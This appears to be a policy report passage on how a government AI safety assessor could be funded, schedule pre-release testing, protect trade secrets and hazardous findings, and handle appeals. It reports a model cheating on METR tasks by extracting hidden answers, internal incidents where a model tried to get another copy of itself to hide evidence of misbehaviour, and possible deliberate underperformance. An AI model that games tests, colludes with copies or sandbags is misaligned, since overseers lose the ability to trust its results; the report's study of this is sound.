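The most capable agents come from the developers under assessment, and a model might overlook the same problems as another model from the same company. An assessor could give the same transcripts to agents from two rival developers and have its own staff examine the cases where the agents disagree. This would reduce its dependence on any one company, but not its dependence on the industry as a whole.

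Using AI agents would shift spending from staff to computing more than it would change the total. Cutting ten posts from IFP's equipped centre would save $3.5 million, but heavy use of agents could easily cost that much, which would raise the computing budget by more than half. The remaining staff would need the skill to notice agents' mistakes, so they would be the hardest to hire.

An assessor can also have private firms build some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the data company Scale AI built to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The government then needs fewer chemists of its own, who are scarce, but Meta, which develops its own leading models, took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Before using such a test to assign binding levels, the government would need to make sure no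 developer had seen the questions.

### Paying for an assessor with fees

Industry fees could fund an assessor instead of taxes, as they largely do at the NRC. The NRC charges each power reactor more than $5 million a year and bills companies roughly $300 an hour to review their applications. The FDA charges about $4.7 million for a new-drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2026, as well as yearly fees for medicines on sale.

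The cost would be small for the AI developers concerned. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If five developers each spent that minimum, a 0.5% levy would raise $83 million a year, nearly the full cost of IFP's equipped centre.

The way an agency charges developers affects both its behavior and theirs. A fee for each release would tempt developers to describe a major new model as an update. Hourly billing would make developers pay for the work they cause, but it would give the agency no reason to finish quickly. A levy on yearly development spending would avoid both problems and would also apply to start-ups with no revenue.

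The main objection to fees is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would also choose its own IVO, so an assessor that assigned strict levels might lose the client. A reactor's owner also pays the NRC but cannot switch to another regulator. If every developer had to pay a levy to the government, which then paid the assessor, the assessor would not lose income by being strict.

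Compulsory fees can still give an industry influence. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates targets for review speed with the companies that pay them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline more often had serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the paper's data. A law could limit this influence by letting developers comment on the size of a levy but not negotiate how the body assesses models.

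Donations are riskier than fees because the donor decides whether to keep giving. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund NIST's work, including talent programmes at CAISI. Such funding may suit fellowships and research, but if an agency assigned safety levels, even a small donation from a developer would raise doubts about the next level it gave that developer.

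Fees would not free an agency from politics. Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year, even though the nuclear industry repays most of it. Congress protects the public share of the FDA's drug budget by letting the agency spend industry fees only if public funding stays above a set level. A similar rule for an AI assessor would stop Congress from using new fees as a reason to withdraw the $10 million that CAISI already receives.

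## Fitting an assessment into a release schedule

Even a well-funded assessor has to work around the developer's launch date. A law on safety levels would have to fix three lengths of time:

- **Testing time** runs from the day the assessor gets a working model to the day it has results.
- **Decision time** runs from the results to the assigned level, and includes hearing the developer's reply.
- **The validity period** runs from the assignment until the level lapses or somebody reopens it.

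The time needed to reach a decision is easy to underestimate because test results can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

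METR considered none of these three figures robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. An assessor making a binding decision would have needed time to redesign the tasks or defend one of the three figures.

### How long testers have had

Developers and testers have published testing times for some releases. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them with an AI model's help and checked some by hand. METR reported its own times for the last two models.

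| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
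| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these testers worked for the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most systemic risks. Many developers publish no testing times, so the list may not be typical. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one developer gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks.

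If a tester gets access too close to release, it may not have time to produce a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

Assessors need more time when they find more cause for concern, so the most worrying models are the least likely to fit into a fixed testing window. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results raise concern, specialists spend another one to two weeks trying to draw out more of the model's ability. If they find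 a large jump in ability, experts spend several weeks on further tests, which may include trials with human volunteers. If "several" means three, a model that goes through every tier could need more than five weeks of testing.

### The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the government's window of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", who get it before the public. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* instead describes the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so if that stage lasted three weeks and the developer left the government's access open, the government could have 51 days before the public launch.

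An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window. President Trump dropped it on 21 May 2026 after AI companies and his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, WIRED reported. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to KION. LaCasse points out in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the signed order is nearly identical to the draft apart from the window.

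The companies' concern about a 90-day assessment window was reasonable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so a 90-day window before the release of Mythos 5.1 would have opened before Mythos 5 was out. OpenAI released Astra 69 days after GPT-5.6.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models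 as close to release as possible.

Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that companies could read the final text at a meeting but not photograph it, so they now rely partly on memory. Its sources still did not know who would review the models or how to begin the process. A developer can plan around a 30-day wait only if it knows which event starts the 30 days.

### How many teams an assessor needs

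Suppose developers release 30 models a year and each occupies one assessment team for 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. Testing them all would take about 630 working days a year. If each team works 220 days a year, the assessor would need at least three teams, and three would have only about ten days each per year left to write new tests.

Even this assumes that releases arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, an average of about 2.5 models are in their assessment windows, but the number exceeds three about 24% of the time. The assessor would need five teams to keep shortfalls to less than 5% of the time.

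Actual releases come in clusters. The dates in miclchen's list, in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and in the developers' announcements show at least nine releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in the year to September 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once:

| Month | Releases |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
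| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; GPT-6 Astra; Opus 5.5 |

The nine models need only 270 team-days of assessment in total, which one team could handle if the assessment windows didn't overlap. But if Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, the date of METR's report, the windows for the three September models would have overlapped from 23 August to 1 September. The assessor would have needed three teams at once to cover two developers, after having none of the nine models to test in July. A single team assessing the September models in order would have delayed Astra by four weeks and Opus 5.5 by more than five.

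At the same rate, six developers would release 27 models a year, close to the 30 in the example. UK AISI's average of about one model a month is roughly half that pace.

### Alternatives to a fixed window

A fixed window is easy for a developer to plan around, but it puts the whole assessment in the busiest weeks before a launch, while other designs spread the work out.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
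|---|---|---|
| Fixed window before release | Developers know the date in advance | The deepest tests may not fit |
| Assessment during training | More time for slow tests | The model keeps changing |
| Staged release | Testing continues while few people have the model | Somebody has to choose the first customers |
| Provisional level | Safeguards apply before testing ends | Some harmless models carry strict safeguards for a while |
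| Periodic review of the company | Covers models used only by staff | New models appear between reviews |

OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Early access gives an assessor time to build difficult tests, but a level based on a snapshot may be wrong for the finished model. The White House's preference for testing nearly finished models makes the level more likely to fit the released model but leaves less time to build those tests. An assessor could run its slow tests during training and repeat the quick automated ones on the final version. It would then need a full testing period before release only if the scores had jumped.

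OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Only a small group of partners got the model at first, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, described a rollout over several weeks. An assessor could use those weeks, but approving individual customers is a poor use of its staff. It could instead publish criteria for early customers and let the developer apply them.

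A provisional level determines which safeguards apply until the assessment is finished. Each new model could start at its predecessor's level, or one level higher if automated tests show a large improvement. The assessor would later confirm or change that level.

METR has already piloted periodic reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October. The roughly six-month interval matches the one for IVO reports in the FRONTIER Act. GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 all came out between the two exercises, so periodic reviews cannot replace the assessment of each model. They can shorten those assessments, because an assessor that already knows a company's filters, logs and staff has less to learn before each launch.

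### When the assessor misses the deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a launch. If CAISI did not finish in time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated this proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Khan objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan proposes either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

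Automatic permission also rewards a developer for being slow to set up access or answer questions. The law could reduce this problem by pausing the review period while the assessor waits for the developer. An automatic block would instead let an understaffed agency hold up the whole industry without finding anything wrong, and the agency would have little reason to hurry.

Under US drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plans to the FDA, unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for FDA approval, even if the agency misses its target date for a decision. The FDA aims to decide within ten months on a standard application and six months on a priority one, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period if the drug is entirely new. A major late addition to the application can extend the target by three months.

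The FDA's timescale would not suit AI, since ten months before Astra's launch OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the FDA's separation of trials from sales would work well for AI, because a trial exposes a limited number of people under close supervision. If an AI assessor missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited group of vetted customers, with the safeguards of the higher level. General release would wait for the assessor's decision, and the assessor could have one short extension if it could explain what remained to be tested. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would always have to wait for the decision, because it could not take them back.

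### When to reopen a level

The UK AI Security Institute's early list of reasons to retest a model includes large updates, new tools such as web search, further training for a specialised field, and outside discoveries that bring out new abilities or defeat safeguards. Because a level depends only on the bare model, some of these events are reasons to review the safeguards but not the level.

| Event | Reopen the level? | Review the safeguards? |
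|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model or adds tools | Yes, if quick tests show a large improvement | Yes |
| Somebody finds a better way to draw out its abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody finds a way round its safeguards | No, unless it reveals a new ability | Yes |
| Customers gain permission to fine-tune it | Only if the assessor had not tested this | Yes |
| Somebody steals the weights, or the developer publishes them | No | Yes |

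Quick automated tests on every update would catch changes that a compute threshold misses. OpenAI already reassesses some updates itself. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which came about two months after the model's first release, covers biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement and safeguards.

A bypass needs the fastest response. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's launch. In such a case, an assessor would have to test the reported bypass within days, with no time for a full reassessment.

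A level should also expire on a fixed date, because gradual improvements in tools and prompting may never trigger any of these reviews.

### Models already in use inside the company

A check before public release can protect the public from customers who would misuse a model, but it comes too late for dangers that arise while only the developer's staff and agents use the model. METR noted in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that automated AI research and models that copy themselves beyond human control could pose risks before public deployment.

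For example, when METR assessed GPT-5.6, OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, but warned that later models might just learn to hide it better. It said that no traditional pre-release test could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

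An assessor therefore needs to set a provisional level before a new model gets broad access to the developer's code and computers. That level would govern security, monitoring and what the model's agents may do. The later assessment could then focus on use by customers. The developer would also need to report internal incidents promptly, so that the assessor could tell when a provisional level was too low. Axios reported in September that the White House framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, even after the Hugging Face breach.

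## Protecting trade secrets and hazardous findings

An assessor that examines an unreleased model learns two kinds of secret. A trade secret is information valuable to a company because its competitors do not have it, such as a training method. A hazardous finding is information that would help someone do serious harm, such as a working method for making a weapon or an unpatched browser flaw.

| | Trade secret | Hazardous finding |
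|---|---|---|
| Whom disclosure harms | The developer | The public |
| Who may know | The assessor's staff on that case, but not rivals | People who can repair or defend against the danger, including rivals |
| Who decides | The developer makes the claim, and an official can overrule it | A public authority with technical advice |
| When secrecy ends | When the information becomes public or loses its value | When a repair is in place, which may be never |

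Suppose an assessor finds a prompt that defeats one developer's biology filters and probably works on other companies' models. The other companies need the prompt to block it, but they do not need to know how the first developer built its filters. The developer could publish its filter design, because that secret is its own, but it should not be free to publish the prompt.

Some information is both a trade secret and hazardous. For example, a filter's design is commercially valuable, and it could also help someone get past the filter and misuse the model. Such information should stay secret until neither reason for secrecy applies.

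### Trade secrets in US law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Congress could therefore protect an agency's staff by listing what the agency must publish about each safety level. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information. A list would also make such lawsuits harder to win.

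The Act does not generally cover the staff of private assessors. A developer would rely on a confidentiality contract to protect its secrets from them, and on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue people who misuse their secrets. The 2016 law protects anyone who confidentially tells an official about a suspected violation of the law. But a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law, so a statute on safety levels would need its own protection for staff who report a danger.

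Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. In most cases where submission was compulsory, courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI developer's internal test reports would easily qualify. A 2016 FOIA amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but courts disagree about what counts as harm. The public therefore cannot rely on FOIA to learn why a model received its level, so the law would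 have to require the assessor to publish its reasons.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. This covers outside experts the Commission appoints to test a model. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it.

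An assessor needs its test data to defend its decision and to compare the model with later ones, so it should keep the data behind a safety level for as long as that level is in force.

EU law lets the Commission refuse public requests for documents if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European journalist could therefore argue that the danger of a model outweighs its developer's interest in secrecy. That argument would not defeat Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, which has no public-interest test.

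### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer could impose security conditions on an IVO's access to unredacted materials only if the conditions were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it could see. But in the separate annual audit, a developer could make the auditor work on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies, and the bill would not require these limits to be narrow.

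The IVO's report would become public in stages:

1. The IVO sends the full report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit what the government sees.
2. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public copy must describe and justify what is missing.
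3. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general may question a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule on it and may read the full report in private.

This procedure suits trade secrets, because the developer knows best which details a rival would want. It suits hazardous findings less well, because the developer is not an expert on national security and would benefit from describing an embarrassing result as dangerous. The IVO, which wrote the report, has no right to ask for a review. The bill could fix this by letting the IVO challenge redactions and by having a government specialist decide what to withhold for public safety.

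The bill exempts IVO reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from FOIA. The exemption doesn't cover the incident reports that developers file under another section, so the government would need another ground to withhold them. It also doesn't cover requests under state public records laws, and the bill is unclear about whether participating state attorneys general would get full or redacted copies.

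A developer could sue an IVO that leaked its training methods. The public would have less protection, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic risks from models it assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If an IVO carelessly let a jailbreak leak and a terrorist used it, the victims probably could not sue the IVO.

### Secrecy rules for hazardous findings

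Under Executive Order 13526, US officials can classify information if they expect its release to damage national security. They must set a date or event for declassification, usually within 25 years. The order forbids them to classify information to hide crimes or mistakes or to avoid embarrassment.

The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it normally could not classify a jailbreak that a private assessor finds while working for a developer. A law on safety levels could instead require the assessor to keep such findings secret, or have the assessor work under a government contract.

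The rule for information about nuclear weapons is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

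A model could combine public facts in the same way, so an uncleared tester might create restricted data on an ordinary laptop. This is a strong reason to leave such tests to the Department of Energy. Biology has no equivalent rule, although a recipe for a pathogen could be just as dangerous.

FOIA makes it hard for an agency to withhold hazardous information that is unclassified. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at a munitions depot could reach. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy cited covers only personnel matters, and pointed to classification and new legislation as alternatives. Exemption 4 would do little to protect results from an agency's own tests, because it covers information obtained from outside the government. Without a specific exemption for such results, an agency might classify entire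 files, which would prevent experts without a clearance from reading them.

Computer security researchers have a better system, called coordinated disclosure, for dangers that someone can fix. The finder of a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the problem. It would make no sense for a pathogen recipe, because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to the pathogen in 90 days. An assessor should instead review the need for secrecy at fixed intervals.

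Government assessors may also have a conflict of interest over software flaws. US agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to use it for spying, and the NSA takes part in those decisions. A law should therefore require an assessor to tell the maker about any serious flaw it finds during a test.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed a hazardous finding (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No software update can fully repair these weaknesses because they lie in the underlying mathematics. Users have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers.

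| Question | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Which methods are unaffected? | The post-quantum standards published by NIST |
| What should organisations do? | Move to those standards, following the NSA's advice |
| Which methods are weak? | Not named |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months", with the exact timelines withheld |

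The companies were right to separate the remedy from the attack, because a bank can change its cryptography without knowing how to break the old version. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the joint statement. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. An assessor that had to release a similar warning should agree on one text with the government and the developer, and all three should publish it on the same day.

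Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

Secrecy makes such claims harder to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. Subtler results, such as a faster attack on AES, may need a formal proof and an expert to confirm that the proof covers the right claim.

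An assessor could check some full attacks on digital signatures without learning the method. It would create a key pair, give the developer only the public key, and ask for a forged signature on a message the assessor chooses. A valid forgery would show that the attack works. The test works only if the attack finishes in a reasonable time, perhaps against a shortened key.

Without the exact timelines, outsiders cannot judge how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses. The dates might reveal how capable the unreleased models were at a given time, but an assessor or a congressional committee could check them in confidence. An assessor would also need to hear of such a finding at once, because it is evidence of the model's safety level. A model that can break widely used cryptography may belong in the highest grade for hacking, even if its developer never releases it.

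### Whom an assessor must tell

| Recipient | What it needs | What the assessor can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The level, the reasons, the test results and any way past the safeguards | Questions for future tests, rivals' secrets, classified intelligence |
| The maker of flawed software | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The AI developer's trade secrets |
| Other AI developers | Attacks that probably work on their models | The first developer's filter design |
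| Other governments | The level, the danger and protective steps | Attack methods they do not need for defence |
| The public | The level, the main reasons and the required safeguards | Working attacks, dangerous instructions, trade secrets |

The assessor should usually report a hazardous finding to the developer first, because the developer can change the filters or suspend access within hours. If the assessor suspects the developer of hiding a danger, it should report to the government first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that voluntary evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board, and then to the government if the board fails to deal with them. A body with legal power to assign levels would not need to wait for the board before going to the government.

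Other governments have a strong claim to know about hazardous findings, because companies sell the same model in many countries. Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government but to no other, although banks everywhere rely on similar methods. A foreign government might use an attack instead of defending against it, so an assessor could share the safety level and the remedy widely, but share the attack method only with governments that need it and have agreed to protect it. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

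### Secure testing arrangements

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) match kinds of access to security risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the UK defence think tank RUSI. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and had financial support from Google. They rate a risk high for a kind of access if that access is a primary way of causing it. The table lists the risks they rate high for six kinds of access, with some of the protections they suggest.

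| Access | Risks rated high | Possible protections |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Getting past its safeguards | A time limit on access; private reporting of jailbreaks |
| Reading weights or activations | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure hardware; no copying out |
| Changing weights | Tampering; removal of safeguards; use in real attacks; access that continues after the test | An isolated environment; automatic expiry |
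| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Approval for each need; secure storage |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage; staff training |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; access that continues after the test | Hardware security keys; automatic expiry |

Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data as a low contributor to real attacks, though they call their ratings indicative and their project did not cover access by government regulators. The rating is reasonable for a list of scores but too low for a transcript in which the model writes a working attack. An assessor should store such transcripts as securely as the model's weights.

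Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights and sensitive records in the building. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But visitors may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating visitors from other teams, supervising them and limiting what they take away.

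A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. It could let an assessor run secret questions on a developer's secret model:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output, such as a score.
2. The processor produces a signed digital fingerprint of the program, so both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
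3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the assessor sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploratory work, where a tester reads each answer before choosing the next question. Researchers have also extracted secrets from some enclaves by tampering with the hardware. The earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI used only small models, so an assessor could not yet depend on this method for a frontier model.

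Logs help trace a leak, but a developer that reads them can learn the test questions. An independent custodian could hold the full logs and show the developer only who connected, when, and how much data left the system. The custodian would open the rest only to investigate a suspected leak.

Staff can also remember secrets and take them to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that negotiators have discussed letting developers' employees watch visiting evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. Hurel and colleagues also list non-compete clauses, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Congress could override that rule with a short, preferably paid, waiting period for assessors, because specialists are scarce.

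A complete ban on assessors working across companies would make safety levels less consistent, because somebody has to compare results from different developers to place their models on the same scale. A separate team could examine each company and send its findings to a small panel, which would see the evidence for each level but not the training methods.

### Whether secrecy defeats accountability

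Confidentiality can keep the public from learning of supervisors' mistakes until after a failure, as happened in US banking. Supervisors grade banks from 1 to 5, and the law generally forbids banks to disclose their grades. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve then published much of the file and concluded that its own staff had not acted forcefully enough.

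Banking has a special reason for secrecy, because publishing a bad grade could cause a run that brings down a bank that might have recovered. Publishing a high safety level for an AI model carries no comparable danger. OpenAI publicly graded its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and released it two days later.

If an agency keeps its criteria secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar models alike. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Some tests may need to stay secret because developers could train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding how each level is defined, who decides or how long a review takes.

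Secrecy about attack methods is easier to defend. Most people do not need a working attack to judge whether an assessor is doing its job, as long as someone independent, such as a judge, a cleared inspector or another assessor, can read the full file and correct mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional committees would receive each emergency order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The public should at least learn that a provisional order exists.

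Developers could still use trade secrecy to hide bad results. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge risk can include what developers consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence, but Reuters' sources said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

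A workable rule would let a developer redact how a safeguard works but not whether it works. For example, the developer could remove the design of a filter but not the finding that the filter was inadequate. If the failure rate would help attackers, the assessor could delay publishing it until the developer had repaired the filter. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the evaluator state whether any redaction matters to the report's conclusions.

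### What a public notice can contain

An assessor can safely publish the model's name, its level for each danger, the main reasons, the extent of testing, the required safeguards and the expiry date. It should withhold test questions, working prompts, technical steps towards a weapon and unrepaired flaws. A notice for an imaginary model might contain the following:

| Item | Public text |
|---|---|
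| Model | Heron 4, made by Example Labs. The assessor holds a digital fingerprint of the tested weights. |
| Levels | Hacking: 3 out of 4. Biology and chemistry: 2 out of 4. Autonomy: 2 out of 4. |
| Validity | From 8 March to 8 September 2027, unless new evidence requires an earlier review. |
| Main reason | With its safeguards off, the model found and exploited new flaws in widely used software without human help. |
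| Evidence | The assessor tested the model for 24 working days and read the developer's full test reports. It had no access to activations. |
| Remaining doubt | Further training did not raise the biology scores, but the assessor could not completely rule out deliberate underperformance. |
| Safeguards | The filters and security meet level 3 for a model on the developer's servers. The developer may not publish the weights. |
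| Withheld information | Two software flaws, until their makers repair them or the assessor reviews the need for secrecy on 8 June 2027; the filter design, as a trade secret. |
| Independent check | A cleared reviewer read the full decision and confirmed that the redactions do not change its conclusions. |
| Developer's response | Example Labs accepts the levels. |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. An inspector can recalculate it to check whether the developer is still using the same weights, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

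A notice like this could help criminals identify which models are worth stealing, although developers' system cards already contain far more detail. The risk is greater for a model the public doesn't know about, because a notice could attract spies and reveal the developer's plans to rivals. The assessor could give that notice to the government immediately and publish it when the model is released. If the developer kept the model for internal use, the law could set a publication deadline, which could be extended only if an independent reviewer agreed.

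## How a developer could appeal

In an appeal, a developer asks somebody with the power to change the agency's decision to judge whether it was right when the agency made it. People also use the word "appeal" for three other ways to dispute a safety level.

| Route | When the developer uses it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | Before the decision, as when an EU developer argues that its model is an exception | Should the assessor choose a different level? |
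| Appeal | Soon after the decision | Was the level right on the evidence? |
| Reassessment | Later, as the EU allows after six months | Is the level still right, given new evidence? |
| Judicial review | Usually after the agency's final decision | Did the agency obey the law and reason sensibly? |

A law that creates an appeal has to settle five points:

- who may appeal
- which evidence the appeal body and the developer may see
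- who has the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive
- whether the level stands during the appeal
- how soon the answer must come

Whether the level stands often matters most. Let *q* be the chance that the level is too high, *F* the cost of keeping a harmless model at the higher level during the appeal, and *M* the cost of leaving a dangerous one at the lower level for the same time. Keeping the level has an expected cost of *qF*, and suspending it costs (1 − *q*)*M*. Suspension is therefore better only when

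*q* > *M* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is nine times *F*, the developer would need a 90% chance of being right. The level should normally stand, but the developer then has a strong claim to a quick answer.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, has the most detailed appeal procedure in any of the AI schemes examined here. It covers emergency orders against models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the House of Representatives bill, a dispute would go as follows:

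1. The Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
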